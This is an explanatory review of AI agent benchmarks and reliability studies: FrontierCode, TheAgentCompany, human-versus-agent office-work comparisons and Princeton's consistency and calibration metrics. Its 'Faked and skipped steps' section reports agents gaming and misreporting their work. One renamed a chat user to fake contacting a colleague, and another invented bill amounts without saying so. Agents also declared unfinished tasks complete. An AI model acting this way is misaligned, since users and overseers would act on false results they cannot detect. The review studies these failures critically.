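The study doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments from a maintainer and revises the change. METR expects better instructions would resolve many of the objections. All five models are now at least a year old. The maintainers worked without the projects' automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which would normally count against a change.

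OpenAI's audit and one of METR's results may both be right, although they seem to conflict. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. But OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is where unfair tests are most likely to be, and METR's 31 changes were not a random sample either. An unfair test also doesn't always cause a wrong rejection, because the agent's change may be wrong anyway.

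METR kept the same tasks but had maintainers judge the code instead of automated tests. Contamination can't explain why the scores fell, because the models' exposure to the tasks in training was the same in both cases. Memorised fixes may even have made the maintainers more likely to accept the code, since the projects had accepted the original fixes.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Human review is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree. FrontierCode attempts to build maintainers' judgement into an automatic grade. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in the results. The first version appeared in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's experiments as one reason for creating it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what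 a change would need before they would merge it.

Some of these criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability. Ordinary tests check some of the criteria, and a language model reads the change to judge others.

Several of the methods address faults described above. If an agent's function name differs from the one in the tests, a language model adapts the tests to match, so a correct solution to the pylint task would no longer fail because of a function name. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add.

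One task asks for a function that prints every warning in a program, and for all existing warnings to use it. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will end up there. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the function, so these attempts scored zero. No test of the program's current behaviour would have found the problem. Whether the problem deserves a zero is debatable, and another maintainer might have merged the change and corrected it.

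Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, describes a harder version of the benchmark with tasks from more projects. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a prompt describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
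|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, on version 2.0 at its launch. The share of its changes that cleared all the blockers must be at least that high, because a change that clears them can still lose points on minor criteria. For example, an agent that clears the blockers 60% of the time and then earns 80% of the points on average would score 48%. The share that clears the blockers better indicates how often maintainers would accept the code. Cognition calls this share the pass rate, but its headline results use the score.

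Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. When the company published *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) in September, the model was within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1. On the new version, it fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the table. This may be because its training suited tasks like those in version 1.1 better than larger ones. Cognition published the table even though its own model does badly in it, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it designs the benchmark to favour its products. Outside checks are still limited. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard and notes that the models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

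It is also unclear how well people would do. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found mistakes in that change. Some of the merged human changes might therefore fail the benchmark's criteria. METR's human baseline was 68%, so even accepted work doesn't pass every review.

### A new task and a meaningful grade

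How well a benchmark score carries over to real work depends on whether the tasks were new to the model and whether the grading measures what the user wants. A benchmark can meet one of these conditions without the other. If OpenAI had replaced all 500 tasks with unpublished ones but kept the same kind of tests, it would have removed the contamination, but some correct solutions would still have failed over a function name and some badly written ones would still have passed. METR's maintainers applied a more realistic standard, but the models may have already known the tasks.

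FrontierCode tries to improve both. Cognition keeps the tasks private, but they come from public projects, so a model may have seen the code and even the original change. Remembering that change is less useful because the reference solutions differ from the originals. Since version 1.1, agents have also been able to look for the answer online, but any run flagged for unfair use of the internet scores zero.

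The main difficulty in ARC-AGI-3 was novelty. There was little doubt about the goal, because a player only wants to complete the level. Software users also want code that their colleagues can understand and change later, but they rarely write this down. The same problem arises outside programming. τ-bench has grading errors, and researchers who study paid freelance work rely on human judges.

The remedy for an agent's failure therefore depends on the cause. If an agent fails because it doesn't know a project's conventions, the user can write them down. FrontierCode's prompts already include the project's testing and style guidelines, so agents' low scores on it mostly come from failing at things that are harder to put into a rule, such as noticing that the same bug exists elsewhere.

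## TheAgentCompany and office tasks in a simulated firm

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 175 tasks set in an invented software company, covering both programming and office work such as finance and administration. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of all tasks and 38% of those in software engineering, but only one of the 12 finance tasks. Programmers publish much more of their work than accountants and office managers do, and the researchers suspect that models see too little private office work in training. That may be part of the reason, but the results suggest that the company's file-sharing site, which the agents could barely use, mattered at least as much.

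### An invented company

The company keeps its code on GitLab, its files and office documents on ownCloud, and its task lists on Plane. Employees chat on RocketChat. All four are real programs that anyone can install, so other researchers can run an identical copy of the company. The agent also has its own workspace with a browser, a code editor and a terminal. The staff list contains 17 colleagues with names, jobs and responsibilities, plus the agent, whose role is "All". A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plays the colleagues.

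To decide which jobs to cover, Xu and colleagues started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. They multiplied the number of people in each occupation by the median salary to get a rough value for its work. Software developers, financial managers, general managers and registered nurses all ranked high. The researchers excluded nursing and other physical work, and chose to simulate a software company because it employs people in several of the remaining occupations.

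The individual tasks are less closely tied to this data. To write them, the team drew on O*NET's task lists, members' work experience and brainstorming with language models, and favoured tasks with a clear goal. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours on the benchmark, or 17 hours per task.

The word "consequential" in the paper's full title seems to refer to this economic weight. Xu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for ignoring how important or time-consuming their tasks were. In a stricter sense, a task is consequential if someone would act on the result, so that an error would do harm. TheAgentCompany imitates such tasks, including payroll checks and tax forms, but its scores don't measure that harm. An agent gets zero for a tax form whether it leaves the form blank or fills it with false figures.

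### Checkpoints and a tax form

Each task has a list of checkpoints worth a certain number of points. Programs check most of them, for example by looking for a file or reading the chat history. In 51 of the tasks, a language model can also act as judge. The score for a task is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns 3 of 4 points scores 0.375, so the last point is worth 0.625. The formula reflects the fact that a nearly finished job is often of little use to an employer.

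One finance task is to complete Section B of Form 6765, which US companies use to claim a tax credit for increasing their research activities (IRS, *Instructions for Form 6765*, 2024). The agent has to open ownCloud in its browser and find the company's accounts and a copy of the tax authority's instructions. A third file, with the researchers' wages, is in its own workspace. It has to use these files to answer 16 questions. Two of them are ambiguous, so it has to find the finance director, David Wong, on RocketChat and ask him. It then has to save the completed form under a specified name.

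Correct answers to all 16 questions earn 5 points, and consulting Wong earns 3. An agent that guesses the two ambiguous answers correctly and never contacts him scores 0.31. One that consults him but makes a mistake on the form scores 0.19, unless the checking program gives partial credit for correct answers. Giving points for consulting Wong as well as for correct answers makes sense, because an agent that guesses correctly on this form may guess wrong on the next one.

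### Results by model and department

In the first version of the paper, from December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 24.0%. Xu and colleagues later added newer models. All the agents in this table used OpenHands, an open-source harness, but the top two used a later version.

| Model | Tasks completed | Score with partial credit | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 27 | $4.20 |
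| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 36.4% | 28 | $4.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% | 29 | $6.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 40 | $0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 15 | $1.30 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's completed tasks account for 30.3 points of its score, and the other 70% of tasks added only 9. Because the benchmark halves the credit for incomplete tasks, the agent earned about a quarter of the available points on the average failed task, so most failures were far from complete.

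Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $14 per completed task and Gemini 2.0 Flash about $5. Flash completed only 11% of its tasks, so its lower cost would help only users who could easily tell which results were good. Flash took more steps than any other model because it often looped or explored aimlessly, while GPT-4o tended to give up early.

The appendix breaks the results down by department:

| Department | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro completed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed |
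|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 11 (39%) | 12 (43%) |
| Software engineering | 69 | 26 (38%) | 21 (30%) |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 (34%) | 8 (28%) |
| Data science | 14 | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |
| Administration | 15 | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |
| Finance | 12 | 1 (8%) | 0 (0%) |

Some departments had so few tasks that one more success in finance would have doubled Gemini's rate there. Combining departments gives a more reliable comparison. Gemini completed 5 of 41 tasks (12%) across finance, administration and data science, about a third of its rate in software engineering.

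### Newer results

The newest published result for the whole benchmark appears to be from June 2025. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) extended OpenHands to create OpenHands-Versa. This agent gets a screenshot of each web page with the buttons and links labelled, whereas the original harness described the page only in text. It can also open PDFs and spreadsheets directly, and every ten steps the harness prompts it to review its progress and make a plan.

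With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new harness raised the number of completed tasks from 46 to 54. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4 raised it further to 58, or 33.1%, with a score of 43.2%. The new harness thus helped more than the newer model, although its gain of eight tasks could be partly luck.

In May 2026, Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company* reported scores on its version of the benchmark, which so far covers 34 of the tasks. Inspect Evals is a collection of tests hosted by the UK government. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed every checkpoint in four of the 34 tasks, while OpenHands-Versa with Claude Sonnet 4 had completed five. The page lists the two agents' scores side by side, but they appear to be on different scales. For a task about creating a database, OpenHands-Versa has 0.44 and Haiku 4.5 has 0.88. Both scores correspond to seven of eight points, because the benchmark's original formula, apparently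 used only for OpenHands-Versa, halves the credit for an unfinished task.

Researchers still use the environment. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds a large set of task-specific tools on top of it, and Harbor's *TheAgentCompany* adapts 174 of the tasks to another testing framework but gives no scores on its page. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows*, published in December 2025, still gives 24% as the benchmark's best result, although Soni and colleagues had reported 33% half a year earlier.

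None of these scores comes from a leading 2026 model, so they can't show how well current agents would do. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, gives some indication. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, the best agent, running on Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of 122 public tasks. The tasks are different, so this result isn't comparable with the scores above, but even recent agents fail more than half of these longer tasks.

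### Faked and skipped steps

In one of TheAgentCompany's tasks, the agent had to ask a particular colleague a question on RocketChat. It couldn't find the right person, so it renamed another user to the name it was looking for. Xu and colleagues call this "deceiving oneself", but it would also have deceived anyone relying on the agent. A program that only checked for a message to a user with that name might have awarded the points. In a real company, the question would have gone to the wrong person, perhaps with confidential figures attached, and the staff directory would now contain a false entry. It would have been more useful for the agent to report that the colleague wasn't there.

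Other agents stopped too soon. One had to introduce itself to people on a team and asked a colleague named Alex whom it should talk to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished.

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 work tasks, some of them from TheAgentCompany, to four agents and to freelancers. When asked to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, one agent couldn't read the scans, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem, even in its own reasoning. In another task, an agent had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied and used reports it found on the web instead. This did little harm because the documents were public, but an agent couldn't replace a company's private documents this way.

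The researchers suspect that training encourages such behaviour when it rewards an agent for producing an output without checking how the agent produced it. This would also explain why the agents usually reached the end of a task even when they had failed an essential step. The false figures are worse than a missing spreadsheet because a manager who opened the file would see nothing wrong.

### Whether private work explains the low scores

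Xu and colleagues offer two reasons why agents did better at software engineering, which most people would find harder than filling in forms. AI developers concentrate on programming, partly because well-known benchmarks such as SWE-bench measure it. Public training data about software is also plentiful, while administrative and financial records mostly stay inside companies.

The benchmark's design makes this plausible. Its software tasks use real open-source projects, including the databases JanusGraph and RisingWave, and models have probably seen their code and documentation in training. The company's accounts are invented, so models trained before the benchmark's release could not have seen them.

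But the results by department don't fit the hypothesis very well. Personnel files are about as private as accounts, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 34% of the human resources tasks, nearly as high a share as in software engineering. It completed only 14% of the data science tasks, even though many data science tutorials and datasets are public.

Whether a task required ownCloud was a better predictor of success. Gemini completed 9 of the 70 tasks that required it (13%) and 44 of the other 105 (42%). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 11% and 36%. RocketChat made much less difference. Gemini completed 29% of the tasks that required it and 31% of the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that low scores on chat tasks show poor communication skills. That view fits weaker models better. GPT-4o, for example, completed 5% of the chat tasks and 11% of the GitLab tasks.

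The departments with low scores also relied heavily on ownCloud. Inspect Evals describes its 34 tasks as needing only ownCloud. Judging by their names, these tasks include 9 of the 14 in data science and 5 of the 12 in finance, but only 3 of the 69 in software engineering. The match isn't perfect, since human resources and administration each have about a third of their tasks among these 34 but scored very differently.

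Part of the trouble with ownCloud came from a pop-up window that appears when the site opens. The original OpenHands agent, which read web pages as text, often failed to click the "x" that closes it. A second harness, OWL RolePlay, used screenshots and had less trouble with the pop-up, but it clicked on the wrong things more often.

OpenHands-Versa also struggled with ownCloud, despite using screenshots. With Claude Sonnet 4, it completed 15% of the 34 ownCloud tasks and 38% of the others. It failed all three software engineering tasks among the 34, so even coding, the agents' best-trained skill, didn't help much there. Soni and colleagues report that their agent often got stuck in loops on the site. In one task, it had to send the HR manager the three favourite drinks from a survey, but it never found the file with the results.

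OwnCloud itself may not explain all the failures on tasks that use it, because those tasks also tend to involve spreadsheets, PDFs and scanned pages. Some of the grading is also faulty. According to Inspect Evals, many of the original checking programs fail correct answers, for instance over small formatting differences in a data science task that asks for numbers, and others require results that the task never mentions. OpenAI found the same faults in the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

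Two small experiments by Wang, Shao and colleagues come closer to separating the causes. In the first, they gave an agent a description of how a person had done the task with the scanned bills. The agent then went through the bills one at a time, copied the figures and got the spreadsheet right. Evidently it could already read the bills but had lacked a good procedure, which more examples of office work in training might supply.

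In the second experiment, an agent called Manus got stuck trying to find the files for a data analysis task. Giving it a description of how a person did the task didn't help. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than it took a person alone. Manus had failed earlier because of trouble with the software rather than with the analysis.

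These are single cases, so they can't show which cause is more common. But they suggest that a company whose agent fails at office work should first try giving it direct access to the files and a written procedure, since both are much cheaper than training a model on private records.

### Limits of the simulation

Xu and colleagues had people complete every task to check that it was possible, but didn't record how often people succeeded or how long they took. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how far 30% is below an ordinary employee's performance.

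Wang, Shao and colleagues fill a small part of this gap by comparing agents with human freelancers. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each of their 16 tasks, and the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed, the agents needed 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate. These figures exclude the time needed to check the agents' work for invented numbers. The study used automatic grading in the style of TheAgentCompany, whereas in the Remote Labor Index people judge whether a client would accept the result.

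The simulated colleagues are another weakness. Xu and colleagues checked 41 tasks that involve them and found only one run that had gone wrong because of a colleague's behaviour. However, in an example in the paper, a simulated colleague named Alex appears to make a mistake, describing Chen Xinyi as a member of the frontend team when the staff list has her as the human resources manager. This didn't cause the agent's failure, but a similar mistake by the simulated finance director could put a wrong figure on a tax form. Real colleagues also make mistakes, and they may take days to reply.

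The tasks are simpler than much real office work. Because programs have to grade the results, most tasks have a definite goal, and the instructions are meant to be clear enough that a person wouldn't need to ask for more information. Xu and colleagues left out creative work, such as inventing a new product, and they warn against using the results to predict whether a whole job will be automated. The benchmark's twelve finance tasks are also too few to measure skill in finance, which the Finance Agent Benchmark tests separately.

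Simple tasks and cooperative colleagues probably raise the scores above what they would be in a real office, while the strict grading and the pop-up lower them. A new run with current models would also risk contamination, because the tasks, the company's files and the checking programs have been public since December 2024.

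## The Princeton study of repeated and reworded tasks

TheAgentCompany's results show how many tasks an agent completed, but not whether it would complete the same ones again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents by repeating tasks, rewording them, and giving the agents faulty tools. The 15 models they tested came out between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steeply over that period, while reliability rose much less. The agents coped well with faulty tools but often did worse on reworded tasks, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

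### Two benchmarks and three disturbances

The study uses two existing benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions with short, exact answers that an agent finds by browsing the web, opening files and reasoning over several steps. People usually get more than 90% right. The researchers used 165 of the questions. τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark, and its airline part grades an agent by the final state of the airline's database.

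Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 have known errors, so the researchers kept only the other 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the corrected version mentions answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights the airline's rules forbid it to cancel. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the 26 remaining tasks, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

Both benchmarks have been public for more than two years, so the models may have seen the tasks in training. The study measures how agents handle variations on possibly familiar tasks, which is a milder test than a new kind of task. The researchers also audited their GAIA harness and found that the folder with each task's input contained the correct answer, and that agents often went straight to websites hosting the answer file. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online results page, explains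 how the team closed these leaks for the final version.

The protocol starts with five ordinary runs of each task. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the likeliest next word. Results still vary, because a server's workload affects how it rounds numbers, and a tiny difference can tip the choice between two words. The agents then faced three disturbances:

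- **Rewording:** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations ("population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?").
- **Faults:** each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, most often a timeout.
- **Altered formats:** the tools returned the same information in another form. For example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

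After each task, the model rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules.

### The twelve metrics

All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
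| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative spread of cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with faults / ordinary accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | the same ratio with altered formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | the same ratio with reworded tasks |
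| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Predictability | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity on tasks with a broken rule |

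The study calculates overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to represent predictability as a whole. It leaves safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a high score.

### The same task with a different outcome

Outcome consistency is highest when every run of a task ends the same way. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. If all five runs succeed, the task scores 1. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures only whether the runs agree, not whether they succeed. If four of the five succeed, p is 0.8 and the task scores 0.36. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, until four readers noticed the mistake.

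With so few runs, luck raises the score. An agent whose success depends on a coin toss will sometimes succeed five times in a row, so its average score over five runs is 0.2 instead of 0. Over three runs it is 0.33. The tracker's current τ-bench scores seem to come from three runs per task. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 attempts. Five runs per task would make 130 attempts, and no number of successes in 130 gives that percentage.

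Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an outcome consistency of 0.83, and Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.76 for a much weaker model from 2024. If each task was run three times, the published figures imply that GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time and another five some of the time, while Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three every time and another seven some of the time. The scores are close because most of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency comes from failing the same tasks on every run.

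Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Part of the reason is probably that a model that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has an outcome consistency of 0.84 with an accuracy of 12.9%, and GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60 with an accuracy of 62.8%.

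Even so, GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 means that it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for at least two fifths of GAIA's tasks. Someone who got a right answer from it once could not count on getting one again when asking the same question.

The agents also tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. This variation matters little to a user who only wants an answer, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

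### Whether straying from the usual path causes failure

Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets, with public records of 22 models attempting each task three times. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used these records to study why a model succeeds on one run and fails on the next. All three runs succeeded for 12.5% of the combinations of model and task, all three failed for 65.0%, and results were mixed for the other 22.5%.

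Lee defines the usual path of a task as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, excluding runs by the model's own family. A run's adherence is the number of tools that appear in both the run and the usual path, divided by the number that appear in either. If the usual path is search, read and write, and a run uses search, read and browse, it shares two of the four tools, so its adherence is 0.5.

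In the combinations with mixed results, the successful runs had an average adherence 0.060 higher than the failed ones. The effect is small, since successful runs were closer to the usual path in only 59.8% of these combinations, and about half would be expected by chance.

Lee concludes that straying from the path causes failure. Each comparison is between successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, so only chance separates them. The gap between them was not detectable in the first half of a run and became clear only near the end. After one unusual tool call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. On this account, an agent drifts off course gradually instead of making a single bad decision early.

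The comparison rules out differences between models and between tasks as explanations. But chance affects everything in a run, including how well the model reads a file and whether it makes a reasoning error. An agent that misreads a file at step 5 may start trying unusual tools at step 15 because nothing is working. The misreading would then cause both the unusual tool use and the failure, and the gap would appear late, as Lee found.

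In some cases, straying from the usual path is nearly the same thing as failing the task. In Lee's main example, the usual path is to fetch some data, write a file and declare the task finished. One run did this in six steps. Another switched to a different way of fetching the data at step 6, made 32 more unusual calls and never wrote the file. Writing the file is both a step on the usual path and the goal of the task, so a run that leaves it out scores low on adherence and fails for the same reason.

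Lee acknowledges that the study is observational and that something unmeasured could cause both high adherence and success. To test this, Lee proposes an experiment that would copy a run three-quarters of the way through, steer one copy back towards the usual tools and leave the other alone. Until someone runs it, the causal claim in the paper's full title is a plausible hypothesis.

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but this probably overstates the practical benefit too. The estimate was calculated rather than tested, and it assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. Across the tasks with mixed results, runs succeed about 49% of the time anyway, so roughly half of the gain could come from trying again. A monitor in real use also couldn't identify which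 tasks have mixed results, and restarting a task that the model always fails adds cost without improving the result.

Lee's counts are more useful than the causal claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had mixed results on 46.8% of the tasks it solved at least once, compared with 85.7% for the weaker o4-mini and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When tasks that a model always failed are left out, stronger models are more consistent, which fits the comparison of GPT-5.5 with Claude 3 Haiku.

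### Calibrated confidence that doesn't identify failures

A user who can't rely on an agent to succeed every time might still rely on it to flag doubtful results, but good calibration isn't enough for that. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and states 80% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user with time to check only 20 results can't tell which to check. A second agent might state 60% confidence on every task it solves and 40% on every task it fails. It is badly calibrated, with a score of 0.6, but its confidence levels separate the successes from the failures perfectly.

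Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident results worked no better for most models than setting aside results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 for discrimination on τ-bench (0.5 is chance), but that score is based on only 16 failed attempts.

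The researchers suggest that training has become better at reducing overconfidence, but higher accuracy alone could explain much of the improvement in calibration on τ-bench. An agent that always stated a confidence of 90% would score 0.31 for calibration at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy (20.5%) and 0.89 at GPT-5.5's (79.5%). The two models' actual scores were 0.33 and 0.89. Calibration can therefore rise this much without any change in how an agent judges its own work, though this doesn't prove that either model always gave the same number. Confidence itself has changed in at least one model, since Claude Opus 4.7 is consistently underconfident on GAIA.

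An airline could do more with good discrimination than with good calibration. If an agent were usually more confident in its correct results than in its wrong ones, the airline could accept the half with the highest confidence and have staff check the rest. With calibration alone, the airline could predict roughly how many customers would get a wrong result this month, but not which ones.

### Broken tools and reworded requests

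Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to altered formats. Claude 3 Haiku, which solved only a fifth of the airline tasks, lost no accuracy when tools failed. GPT-5.2 was an exception, as its accuracy on GAIA fell to 62% of its usual level with faults.

The fault test may have been too easy. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so at a fault rate of 20%, only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. The agent would see an error in only about a third of runs with 20 tool calls. Rabanser and colleagues say that their disturbances cover only some of what agents face in practice. Deliberately planted hazards, as in the BACKDROP benchmark, are harder.

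Rewording reduced accuracy more, mainly on GAIA, where scores range from 0.66 to 1.00, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.86 because its accuracy fell from 76% to about 66% when the same questions were reworded in a more casual style. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy. The researchers think this is because an airline agent has only a few tools and valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same steps. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to a completely different search.

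The rewordings themselves may account for some of the difference. GPT-4o was told to preserve all the information, but the paper describes only one check, which removes formatting debris and very short texts. In the example above, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, while one rewording asks directly for the population of Paris, which removes two of the steps. Other rewordings could lose a detail and make a question harder. GAIA counts only exact answers, so losing an instruction about units or rounding could turn a success into a failure.

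### Wrong charges and refunds

For the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked whether the agent verified customers' identity, made only authorised changes, got the amounts right and resisted pressure to bend the rules. The most common violation for every model was getting an amount wrong, such as refunding more than the customer paid, charging the wrong fee or giving a credit of the wrong value.

Newer models break the rules much less often. The tracker's figures imply that Claude 3 Haiku broke them in 50 of its 78 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 5 of its attempts. The remaining violations are about as serious as before. On a scale that counts a minor violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1, the average was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5.

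Such errors cost the company money, and some are hard to notice because a customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to complain. A company may also have to honour what its software tells people. Rabanser and colleagues describe the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, but a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for what the chatbot said and ordered it to pay damages.

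These violation counts depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it judged. The researchers list checks against human judgement as future work. To catch wrong amounts, a company can use an ordinary program instead of a language model to compare each refund with the fare paid and stop any that exceeds it.

### How far reliability has improved

The table combines figures from the tracker's pages, including Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

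| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
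| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

Accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while reliability rose by 0.04. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

The two scales make the contrast look larger than it is. Reliability has less room to rise, because even an agent that fails seven in eight GAIA tasks scores 0.69 out of a possible 1. It is fairer to compare how much of the possible improvement each measure has made, and on that basis reliability has still improved less than accuracy, but not dramatically less. From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged over both benchmarks, the error rate fell by about three quarters and the gap between reliability and a perfect score fell by about half.

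Some of the gain in reliability is a gain in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as "independent of raw accuracy", but one of them, the Brier score, depends on it. On τ-bench, an agent that always stated 90% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.35 if it were as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku and 0.83 if it were as accurate as GPT-5.5. The two models got 0.38 and 0.84. The Brier score makes up a third of the overall reliability score. Averaged over both benchmarks, GPT-5.5 is only slightly more robust than Claude 3 Haiku (0.96 against 0.92) and equally consistent (0.72), so nearly all of its lead in reliability comes from the Brier score.

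The overall score is hard to interpret because agents score higher for failing consistently, and because it includes accuracy as part of reliability. Someone choosing an agent would learn more from the individual metrics, and most from the share of tasks that the agent solves on every run.

### Objections to the study

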